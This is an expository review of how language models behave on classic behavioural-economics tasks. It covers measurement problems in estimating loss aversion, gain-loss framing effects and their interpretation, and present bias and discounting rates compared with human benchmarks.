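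Researchers also define λ in different ways. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) lists several definitions, including the ratio of the value of a loss to the value of an equal gain at every amount, the same ratio at one unit of money, and the ratio of the value curve's slope just below zero to its slope just above zero. These definitions all give the same number if gains and losses have the same exponent. If the exponents differ, λ depends on the unit of money. For example, if the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and λ is 2 with amounts in dollars, entering the same amounts in cents changes λ to 1.26, even though the choices are the same.

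### Why the lotteries must mix gains and losses

In a choice among losses alone, λ multiplies the value of both options and so cannot change which one is better. All it can change is how reliably the chooser picks the better one, and the formula already has a parameter for this, the decisiveness μ. If *u* is the value of each option before the multiplication by λ, the probability of choosing A is

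$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu\lambda\,(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

The choices determine only the product μλ. Someone with a λ of 2 and a μ of 1 behaves like someone with a λ of 1 and a μ of 2. λ does not appear in lotteries with only gains, so a researcher could estimate μ from those and divide the product by it. The result measures loss aversion only if the chooser is equally decisive about gains and losses.

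The fits by Ge and colleagues don't measure loss aversion, because none of their lotteries mixed gains with losses. The version of their formula with λ gave estimates of 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 0.01 for GPT-4.1 and 66 for people. The fitting procedure searched only between 0.01 and 1,000, so the models' estimates are the ends of that range. The second version has separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses instead of λ. Without mixed lotteries, it is the same formula rearranged, and the ratio equivalent to λ is 0.8 for GPT-5.1 and about 0.0001 for people. Ge and colleagues point out the problem and prefer the second version for that reason.

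Mixed lotteries can also fail to measure loss aversion if the chooser always gives the same answer. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to act out fear, it refused every bet. Such answers show at most that the model would have required a gain larger than any on offer, which could reflect either a very large λ or a strong bias against betting regardless of the stakes.

### How loss-averse people are

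Tversky and Kahneman estimated the famous loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 from hypothetical choices made by 25 graduate students at elite American universities. It is a median, and they published no mean or measure of spread with it. Brown and colleagues gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles, with a median of 1.69 and a mean of 1.97, and 94% of the estimates were above 1. In the published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), they put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

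In a smaller analysis, Walasek and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from 17 articles on mixed lotteries, fitting one formula to all of them. The average λ was only 1.31. This may be the fairer comparison for language models that face mixed lotteries, although it rests on just 19 estimates.

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is general. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that losses do not usually have more impact than gains, and that inertia can explain much of the evidence, such as owners' reluctance to sell. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015) that loss aversion depends on the range of amounts people see. Their participants looked loss-averse when the gains covered a wider range than the losses, and the pattern reversed when the losses covered the wider range. Quentin André and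 Bart de Langhe replied in 2021 that the groups had faced different sets of lotteries, and that the lotteries common to both groups gave no evidence of a reversal.

Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) defend loss aversion as a real effect but describe it as variable. They report that it is generally stronger for large one-off stakes, weaker in experienced people and perhaps weaker in places such as casinos. It also differs a lot between people but is stable over time within each person. If they are right, there is no single human λ to compare a model with. A comparison should at least use similar stakes and a similar range of amounts.

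### Nine models on small stakes

The most careful measurement of λ in language models so far is by Marks and Vollberg, who tested nine chat models in June 2026. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 separate runs, with every choice in its own prompt. A third of the choices were between a guaranteed £0 and a mixed gamble, which had an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. The losses ranged from £0.20 to £12, and the gains from roughly half to three times the loss. The gamble appeared equally often as option A and option B.

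They estimated λ from the mixed gambles, using separate exponents for gains and losses. This makes λ depend on the unit of money, so the third column below shows the gain that would offset a 50% chance of losing £10, calculated from each model's fitted curves. The last column covers all gambles with the same expected value as the sure option, including those with only gains or only losses.

| Chooser | λ | Gain that offsets a £10 loss | Gamble taken at equal expected value |
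|---|---|---|---|
| People (1992 medians) | 2.25 | £25.10 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £14.00 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.50 | 32% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.20 | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.40 | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.00 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.20 | 26% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.03 | £10.10 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £11.00 | 23% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.88 | £4.50 | 57% |

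The search allowed any λ from 0.1 to 10, so none of these values is at the edge of the range. Seven of the nine models would accept a risk of losing £10 only if the possible gain was at least £10.10 to £11.20, depending on the model. This is far from the human median and closer to neutrality than even the λ of 1.31 from the raw-data analysis.

The two outliers deserve little weight because prospect theory explains their choices worst. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 32% of the time when it was the better option and 23% when it was the worse one, and the theory predicted its choices less well than assuming a constant rate of gambling would. GPT-4o Mini gambled more than half the time when gambling was the worse option. Llama 4 Maverick's λ also depends partly on the currency unit. With amounts in pence, the same curves would have a λ of 2.95, although a £10 loss would still weigh only 1.16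 times as much as a £10 gain.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how they would feel about each win or loss, on a scale from −50 to 50. Eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at 50, but losses of that size at only about −25. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses about equally strongly. When all the outcomes appeared in one prompt, the imbalance disappeared for GPT-5 Nano and slightly reversed for Kimi K2.5. The models' choices also did not show the imbalance, so a model's rating of how bad a loss would feel is a poor guide to how it will choose.

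For those two models, the researchers also varied what else the prompt contained when the models chose, and fitted a simpler formula with one exponent to all three kinds of gamble. Kimi's λ was 1.07 when it saw each gamble on its own, 1.18 when it could also see its earlier answers, and 1.28 when it saw all the gambles in one list. Walasek and Stewart's account would predict an increase, because the gains in the experiment tended to be larger than the losses. But GPT-5 Nano's λ stayed at or below 1.04 throughout, so the support for the account is weak and comes from only one model.

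### Estimates at the limits of the search

The values of λ that Wang and colleagues fitted are much more scattered, from 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4.00 for GPT-5 Mini. Both extremes appear to be limits of the search. When the lotteries expressed probabilities in words instead of percentages, Llama's estimate stayed at exactly 0.010 in all four rounds, while Qwen2.5 7B's jumped to exactly 4.000 and stayed there. In two of those rounds, Qwen's 95% interval covered the entire range from 0.010 to 4.000. Wang and colleagues call the 0.010 estimates boundary values. GPT-5 Mini's estimate of 4.00 therefore doesn't establish that it weighs losses four times as heavily as gains.

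The first round of rewording changed only lotteries without losses, but Qwen2.5 7B's λ still went from one limit to the other, and Mistral 7B's fell from 0.57 to 0.01. The search estimates all the parameters together, so a change in the fitted curvature can also alter λ. The prompts also included recent choices, so the rewording may have affected the model's answers to the unchanged lotteries.

The design can barely measure a λ close to 1. Only seven of its 35 rows mix gains and losses. In the first of these, the safer option is an even chance of winning $25 or losing $4, and the riskier one is an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21. The riskier option adds $5 to the possible gain and $17 to the possible loss, so a chooser with linear values is indifferent at a λ of 5/17, or 0.29. The other six rows give indifference points of 1.53, 1.71, 2.42, 3.63, 4.83 and 9.67. Because no row falls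 between 0.29 and 1.53, consistent choosers with a λ of 0.5, 1 and 1.4 would all give identical answers. An estimate in that gap, such as Qwen2.5 32B's 1.21, depends on how the model's inconsistency varies from row to row and on a choice rule that has no separate term for inconsistency.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues' results are too imprecise to count against Marks and Vollberg's. Marks and Vollberg used many closely spaced amounts and found values near 1. Wang and colleagues used a coarse list and got values on both sides of 1, several of them at the limits.

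### Neutrality or arithmetic

A λ near 1 could mean that a model weighs gains and losses equally, or that it calculates two expected values and picks the larger. In the second case, λ is 1 regardless of how the model would choose if it could not calculate.

Some of the models do follow expected value closely, and GPT-5 Nano did so on almost all the coin flips. In a second experiment, Marks and Vollberg replaced the coin flips with stocks that would rise or fall by stated percentages. When GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 saw all the stocks in one list, they bought essentially every time the expected return was positive, and never when the possible gain equalled the possible loss. The fitted λ was 1.106, but with linear values any λ between 1 and about 1.11 would predict the same choices, because the closest unequal amounts in the experiment were 9% and 10%. Marks and Vollberg therefore label such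 estimates uninterpretable.

A model that turns down an even bet may be loss-averse, or it may just break ties in favour of the sure option. Gambles without losses could distinguish these explanations. A loss-averse chooser that values money linearly has no reason to prefer a sure £5 to an even chance of £10, while a model with the tie-breaking habit would take the £5. Marks and Vollberg's experiment included such gambles, but the published rates for ties combine them with gambles that mix gains and losses.

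Arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 70B took the better gamble only 73% of the time and the worse one 21% of the time, so it was not calculating reliably, yet its λ was 1.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also departed from expected value fairly often without showing much loss aversion. Their inconsistency makes these estimates less certain, but with a λ of 2 they would refuse most bets where the possible gain is one and a half times the possible loss.

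A better test would give a model the same closely spaced coin flips twice, once with room to work out the answer and once requiring an immediate reply. If λ were higher in the second case, calculation had been masking some loss aversion. Wang and colleagues forbade GPT-5 Mini to calculate expected values, and its λ was at the upper limit, but their seven mixed rows are too few to show whether the ban was the cause. Researchers can also use losses without stated odds, which leave the model no expected value to calculate. For example, people usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay for it, which many economists attribute to loss aversion. The Qwen3 model that followed expected value on Tak and colleagues' coin flips asked less as a seller than it offered as a buyer.

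## Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently. In the coin flips that measure loss aversion, by contrast, losing leaves a person poorer. Framing effects violate description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Expected utility theory assumes this rule because it assigns utilities to outcomes, not to their descriptions.

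The matched pair with bonuses of 1,000 and 2,000 shows such a breach. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 original, a different group of people answered each question. Adding the bonus to each outcome gives identical final sums:

| | Sure option | Gamble, at even odds | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1,000, then gains | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, or 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 84% |
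| Bonus of 2,000, then losses | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 2,000 − 0 = 2,000, or 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 | 31% |

People apparently set the bonus aside, since they keep it whatever they choose, and judge only what comes next.

The disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, does the same with lives. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Under the gain wording, one programme saves 200 people, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Under the loss wording, 400 people die with the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. The sure programme attracted 72% of people under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording. The usual score is the difference between the two shares:

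$$F = P(\text{sure} \mid \text{gain wording}) - P(\text{sure} \mid \text{loss wording})$$

For people, the score is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) applied the same score to an open-weight model and found an effect only when the prompt named the experiment.

### Neighbouring effects

Loss aversion does not cause the reversal in the disease problem, because λ cancels when both options are gains or both are losses. Curvature is enough on its own. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the gamble's value relative to the sure programme is

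$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 600^{0.88}}{200^{0.88}} \approx 0.88 \text{ for lives saved}, \qquad \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 600^{0.88}}{400^{0.88}} \approx 0.95 \text{ for lives lost}$$

The chooser values the gamble as a smaller gain than the sure programme under one wording and as a smaller loss under the other, and so picks the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second. A model with a λ of 1, like most of those Marks and Vollberg tested, could therefore still show a large framing effect.

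The reflection effect also differs from a framing effect. It is the switch from the sure option to the gamble when likely gains become likely losses, as seen in the fourfold pattern. The outcomes themselves change, and a utility function with a bend at current wealth would permit both choices. Ge and colleagues found conversational models more frame-sensitive than people, but under their measure a consistent chooser swaps options when gains become losses, which fits changed outcomes better than changed descriptions.

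A model whose answers vary with any rewording will also give different answers to the gain and loss versions of a question. A framing effect should therefore go in a predicted direction and be larger than the change caused by rewordings that keep the same gain or loss frame.

Some researchers use the word "framing" more broadly. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 54,756 questions about law, medicine, finance and household robotics. Many were leading questions that named a right or a wrong answer. For example, a model might read about someone planning a small-claims case and be asked whether this was a "consumer" question, when the right label was "courts". On multiple-choice questions, nine open-weight models were right 55–62% of the time with neutral wording and 70–90% of the time when the question named the right answer. None of them answered every yes-or-no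 version of any one case correctly, but this was always unlikely, because each case had about 63 such versions and the models' average accuracy on them was only 52–61%. These questions have right answers, and the results measure suggestibility more than attitudes to risk. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses the word for pairs such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" in tests of social bias.

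### Six models on mirrored scenarios

The most direct recent test is *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and presented each in a gain and a loss wording. The sure option always keeps a third of what is at risk. In two scenarios the gamble has a one-in-three chance of keeping everything, and in the other two its chance of success is somewhere between 10% and 50%. They randomized the order of the options and collected 120 answers per wording from each model, at temperature 1 and without written reasoning.

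In a further condition, the model could first choose up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options, covering matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the share of sure choices without cards, then the gap between the wordings in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
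|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, every model shifted in the human direction, and four of the six shifted by more than the 50 points in the original human experiment. But the size of the shift depended heavily on phrasing. Across the original scenarios and two paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the shift varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A score from a single vignette can therefore badly misstate the size of the shift, even when the direction is reliable.

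Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they pushed the models towards the sure option under both wordings. When nearly every answer is the sure option, the gap between wordings is small even if the wording's effect on the log odds is unchanged. The smaller gaps with cards therefore do not show that more information makes models less sensitive to wording. Suppose that the loss wording lowers the log odds of choosing the sure option by 2.1. This reduces a 90% share to 52%, but a 99% share only to 92%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this pattern. Its gap fell from 27 points without cards to 7 with four, while the estimated effect of loss wording on the log odds was about −2.1 in both cases.

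The same ceiling can hide an effect completely when software only returns the most likely option. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On the original disease problem, the loss wording lowered Jev's share of sure choices only from 100% to 97%, a score of 0.03. But it raised the average probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points, almost enough to change the choice. On an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the sure option every time, and the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. Judged by its choices alone, Jev seems almost immune to framing, but its probabilities change strongly with the wording, in a direction that depends on the scenario.

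### When the situation changes along with the wording

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) looked for framing effects in longer stories. He describes his experiments as the first tests of prospect theory on language models, but Binz and Schulz had already found a framing effect in GPT-3 in 2022, and Jia and colleagues had fitted prospect theory to three models in 2024. His scenarios were new, which reduces the chance that the models had seen them in training. Three were civilian and three were international crises, one of which also appeared in French. Each offered three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points.

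GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 without it each answered every version 25 times. Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2, then subtracted the average under the gain story from the average under the loss story. A positive number means more risk-taking under the loss story.

| Scenario | Average of the five models | Range across models |
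|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

Payne reports in the abstract that framing effects are far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. By these figures, however, the two largest average shifts are both in civilian scenarios, although one is in the opposite direction to what prospect theory predicts. The shifts in the military scenarios are more consistent in direction.

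The championship result is also not a framing effect, because the two stories describe different situations. In the gain story, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead is very attractive, while the riskiest option leaves the game tied three times out of four. In the loss story, the team is 15 points behind, so conceding half a point less achieves nothing and a coach has little reason to be careful. The models chose the riskiest option 1% of the time in the tied game and 86% of the time when trailing. A coach who cared only about winning could make the same switch without being inconsistent.

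The career scenario has a similar problem, because the loss story places the worker in a declining industry with widespread layoffs and the gain story describes growing fields. The two military scenarios are closer to a fair comparison. Each keeps the same background and points on offer in both stories, but the loss story describes the permanent loss of the state's own territory, and the gain story describes an opportunity to extend its control. In the border dispute, the models chose a matching military deployment 75% of the time under the loss story and 32% under the gain story. They almost never chose the all-out attack in English.

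Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation. The models answered that they were indifferent 396 times out of 400, and when he required a choice, they always took the sure option. He concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. But o3's published working uses a value function that is linear in points, which makes the three options equal by definition. The result shows that the models can calculate three equal averages. It is weaker evidence about whether gain and loss wording would matter in a short problem that didn't specify how to value points.

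The tied expected values may also explain why Payne found no systematic difference between reasoning and conversational models, whereas Ge and colleagues found a sharp one. In each of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option had a higher expected value, so a model could choose by calculation alone. In Payne's scenarios, the options had equal expected values, so a model needed some other basis for choosing. In one answer, o3 calculated that all three options were worth half a point, then chose military deployment for its strategic signalling. In another, it made the same calculation and chose to negotiate. A model that always picks the option with the highest expected value when there is one may still depend on wording when the options tie, as they do in the disease problem.

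Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report an even broader effect across 82 models from 11 families. In their game, everyone votes for A or B. A voters always survive, and B voters die if B gets less than half of the votes. The first prompt states that anyone who chooses A will survive and that anyone who chooses B will die if B lacks enough support. The second states that B voters die if most people choose A, and that everyone survives if most people choose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times at temperature 0.1. The share choosing B rose from 4.3% with the first prompt to 68.8% with the second.

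Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent and support this with a table of outcomes. The outcomes match whenever one side has a majority, but at exactly 50% the first prompt spares the B voters and the second leaves their fate unspecified. This hardly matters in a large vote, but other differences do. The first prompt specifies that every living human must vote, while the second refers only to "people". The first also makes it obvious that A is always safe, while the second makes it obvious that a majority for B saves everyone. In each case, readers have to work out the other fact themselves.

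The game also has no stated odds, because the danger of choosing B depends on how other people vote. If they read the same prompt, wording that emphasises universal survival is a reason to expect more of them to choose B. That makes B look safer and gives someone who cares about the total number of survivors more reason to choose it, so the wording can change a sensible voter's choice. The 64.5-point shift is strong evidence that a prompt's emphasis affects models' choices, but the disease problem's 50-point score measures something different. The shift was 25 points in answers with visible reasoning and 76 in the rest. The two sets of answers come from different mixes of models, so reasoning may not be the whole cause of the difference, but the difference is what one would expect if reasoning helps a model work out what each prompt leaves unstated.

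### Gain and loss wording in advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a much more closely matched pair of descriptions. In its 240 scenarios, a user asks for advice about health, money, education and careers, or legal matters. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The success probabilities were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

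The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain". Of these changes, 60% were from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and another 32% were from "yes" to "uncertain". GPT-4o Mini changed its answer most often, in 63% of cases, and the other six models did so in 22–33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues had found close to risk-neutral, changed its answer in 33% of cases.

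The loss wording in Zhang and colleagues' prompts made the models more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it makes people and models gamble more. This is because the disease problem describes both options as losses, and only the gamble offers a chance of avoiding the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, the wording applies only to the action under consideration, so mentioning failure makes that action less attractive. Psychologists call this attribute framing and treat it separately from the risky-choice framing of the disease problem, and a model could be prone to only one of them.

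Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the changes were random variation. When they gave three of the models conversational versions of the prompts, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7% of the time, and answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34% of the time. Telling the models to rely on the probabilities and ignore the phrasing reduced disagreement between opposite wordings to 23%. Stating both probabilities in every prompt (60% that it will work, 40% that it will not) reduced it to 7%, about the level of random variation. Consistent advice is not necessarily good advice, and most of the scenarios give too little information to settle which answer was right, but the advice users get about their savings should not depend on whether a form reports the success rate or the failure rate.

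### Are the descriptions really equivalent?

A framing effect is a mistake only if the two descriptions mean the same thing. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that the descriptions in the disease problem often do not. Many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, just as someone who says they have two spare tickets might have three. On that reading, the sure programme saves 200 or more, which is better than the gamble's average of 200. Similarly, "400 people will die" means 400 or more, so the sure programme saves at most 200 and the gamble is better. Someone trying to save as many lives as possible would then choose as most people do. When Mandel added "exactly" to the numbers, the framing effect disappeared, and when he added "at least", it came back.

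Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised a broader objection in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Speakers do not choose at random between two descriptions, even when both are true in the same circumstances. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so the phrase is evidence that it was. Similarly, a doctor who mentions the survival rate may be hinting that the treatment is worth having. A listener who responds to the hint is using evidence, because logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information.

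Defenders of the standard view can cite a 2016 study by Chick, Reyna and Corbin, which reported that framing effects persisted when participants were told clearly that the numbers were exact, so Mandel's reading may not explain every case. They can also argue that this reading fits the cash bonuses poorly, because few people would take a sure loss of 500 to mean 500 or more. Information leakage is harder to exclude, since participants do not know that the experimenter assigned the wording at random. But a hint that reveals little can justify giving up only a little expected value. The standard problems cannot test whether people give up more than that, because their options have equal expected values and the faintest hint could break the tie. If a chooser gave up 50 expected lives to follow the wording, the hint would have to be very informative to justify it.

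Some of the model studies have a simpler flaw, which is that the gain and loss versions may not describe the same outcome. In Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario, 600 people will be "affected", and the gain version never mentions death, while the loss version has 400 people dying for certain. Someone who assumed that the people not saved would only be ill could choose differently in the two versions without being inconsistent. This pair accounts for almost all of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o when they could read cards. It cannot account for the whole effect when the models had no cards, because every model also had a gap of at least 23 points in the half of the experiment that used only the gain version of the outbreak and had losses of equipment and forest.

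Information leakage is probably a more plausible explanation of framing effects for language models than for people. Predicting text rewards a model for learning which circumstances go with which phrases, including when "200" means at least 200. In a short prompt, the wording is also all the evidence the model has. An adviser might reasonably guess that someone who writes about a 40% chance of failure is worried and wants a careful answer. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since stating both probabilities rules out the "at least" reading and removes any hint given by the choice of which one to state. The results fit an ordinary framing bias equally well, because stating both probabilities also shows the model the gain and the loss together.

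The objection is weaker as a defence of the models' choices. Much of the text that AI agents process comes from templates and other software, where a database field may be the only reason a success rate appears instead of a failure rate. In those cases, a model would be wrong to infer a speaker's opinion from the wording. The results also don't look like a consistent response to a real hint. For Jev, the loss wording made the gamble more attractive in one scenario and less attractive in another. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, paraphrases with the same numbers and the same frame changed some gaps by tens of points.

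Researchers could test the explanations separately by writing "exactly" before every number and telling the model that the wording was chosen at random. They could also vary the sure option's value from slightly below the gamble's to slightly above it, and find the difference at which the wording no longer changes the model's choice. This would measure the framing effect in lives or dollars, which a difference between two percentages cannot do.

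## Present bias and hyperbolic discounting

Someone who takes $50 today over $60 in a month may simply be impatient. But if the same person would choose the $60 when both payments were a year further off, that is a preference reversal, like the one in Laibson's massage example. Exponential discounting rules out such reversals. Most researchers who have tested language models on delayed rewards did not vary how far off each pair of payments was, so their results show how impatient a model is but not whether its preferences change as the payments get closer.

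### Three discount curves

Impatience means valuing a reward less because it comes later. On the exponential curve, the constant rate *k* describes it completely. The hyperbolic curve, which psychologists often fit to the choices of people and animals, starts at the same rate and then flattens:

$$V = \frac{X}{1 + kt}$$

At a delay of *t* days, a reward's value falls by a proportion *k*/(1 + *kt*) per day. If *k* is 0.013, the loss is 1.3% a day at first and 0.23% a day after a year.

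Laibson's 1997 model of the saver who keeps putting off saving uses a third curve, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

$$V = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } t = 0 \\ \beta\,\delta^{t} X & \text{if } t > 0 \end{cases}$$

The factor δ works like ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion, however long the delay. If β is 0.7, for example, it takes 30% off. This reduction represents present bias, and it disappears when β is 1.

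The table applies each curve to $50 and to $60 paid 30 days later, first with the $50 available now and then with both payments pushed back a year.

| Curve | $50 now | $60 in 30 days | $50 in 365 days | $60 in 395 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (k = 0.013) | $50.00 | $40.62 | $0.43 | $0.35 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.013) | $50.00 | $43.17 | $8.70 | $9.78 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 0.9995) | $50.00 | $41.37 | $29.16 | $34.47 |

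All three choosers take the $50 when it is available now. A year further off, the exponential chooser still prefers the $50, while the other two prefer the $60. No exponential chooser can reverse, because the ratio of the two values is

$$\frac{60\,e^{-k(s+30)}}{50\,e^{-ks}} = 1.2\,e^{-30k}$$

and the distance *s* to the first payment cancels out.

The hyperbolic chooser plans on the $60 until about 73 days before the $50 is due, then switches to the $50. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when the $50 becomes immediate. If both payments are put off by 30 days, the hyperbolic chooser still takes the $50, but the quasi-hyperbolic one takes the $60. Offering the choice at two delays can therefore reveal a reversal, but at least three are needed to tell which of these curves produced it.

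### The same pair at two distances

A choice of $50 now over $60 in 30 days fits an exponential *k* above 0.0061, a hyperbolic *k* above 0.0067, or a β below about 0.83. A questionnaire of such choices usually yields a single *k*, which assumes the shape of the discount curve instead of testing it. Questions about many delays can show the curve flattening, which lets a researcher predict a preference reversal, but only by assuming that nothing except the delay from today matters. To observe a reversal, the researcher has to offer the same pair of rewards, with the same gap between them, both soon and far in the future.

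Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models, all now superseded, for present bias. They generated 1,000 test pairs from business scenarios, such as a manager deciding on a product launch. One version of each pair offers a smaller reward immediately or a larger one later, and the other moves both rewards into the distant future. The models could reason freely before answering on a seven-point scale. A positive score means the model favoured waiting more when both rewards were far off, and random answers average zero.

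The average score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored 0.80, Qwen2.5 72B 0.42, GPT-4o 0.22 and GPT-4o Mini 0.03. Most of the models thus shifted in the human direction, but the scores do not show how many reversed their choice. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a move from 7 to 5 on the scale scores 0.29 without crossing the midpoint. An average of 0.24 could therefore come from a few complete reversals or from many small changes in the strength of a preference.

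A shift also does not prove that a model discounts hyperbolically. The model may treat 52 and 56 weeks as practically the same and compare only the amounts, which would produce the same answers without any discount curve. Adding intermediate distances would help distinguish the two explanations, since a discount curve implies that each chooser switches at a definite point.

### More or less patient than people?

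Early measurements suggested that models were more impatient than people. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum now. Only three passed a basic check that they preferred some money to none and valued it less the later it came. All three discounted more steeply than people had in earlier research.

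Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, set the sooner payment a month away to keep present bias out of their test. They offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that. GPT-3.5 took the later payment 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% a year made almost no difference. Its choices depended on the dates, and on the amounts only when the dates were the same. GPT-4 responded to interest but took the later payment only 16% of the time. In a version with dollars, its discount rate was 119% a year, compared with 4–30% in comparable human studies.

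In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The models' hyperbolic discount rate *k* was between 0.0016 and 0.0025 per day, compared with 0.013 for people. By this measure, the models were five to eight times more patient than people.

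However, the models in these studies differ much less than the human benchmarks do. The next table converts each published rate into the sum today that would be as good as $100 in a year. (The questionnaire's delays are all shorter than a year, so its rows are extrapolations.)

| Chooser | Published rate | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People, dollar studies cited by Goli and Singh | 4–30% a year | $77–96 |
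| Qwen3 8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 a day, hyperbolic | $63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 a day, hyperbolic | $52 |
| GPT-4 | 119% a year | $46 |
| People, 27-item questionnaire | 0.013 a day, hyperbolic | $17 |

The "impatient" GPT-4 and the "patient" Qwen3 4B are only $6 apart, and both fall between the two groups of people. If Goli and Singh had compared GPT-4 with the questionnaire's human sample, they would have called it patient.

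The amounts and delays probably explain part of the gap between the human groups. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and the questionnaire offers sums around the price of a meal or a pair of shoes. Its delays are also days and months instead of years. If people's discount rates fall with delay, a rate measured over short delays will be higher than one measured over long delays. The choice of model matters too, but no study has given GPT-4 and the 2026 models the same test, so there is no evidence of a trend towards patience.

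All these estimates also assume that value is proportional to money. If each extra dollar matters less to a chooser than the last, it has less reason to wait for a larger sum, and the estimates overstate its impatience. Indifference between $50 now and $60 in 30 days implies an exponential discount rate of 0.0061 per day if value is linear in money, but half that if value grows with the square root of money.

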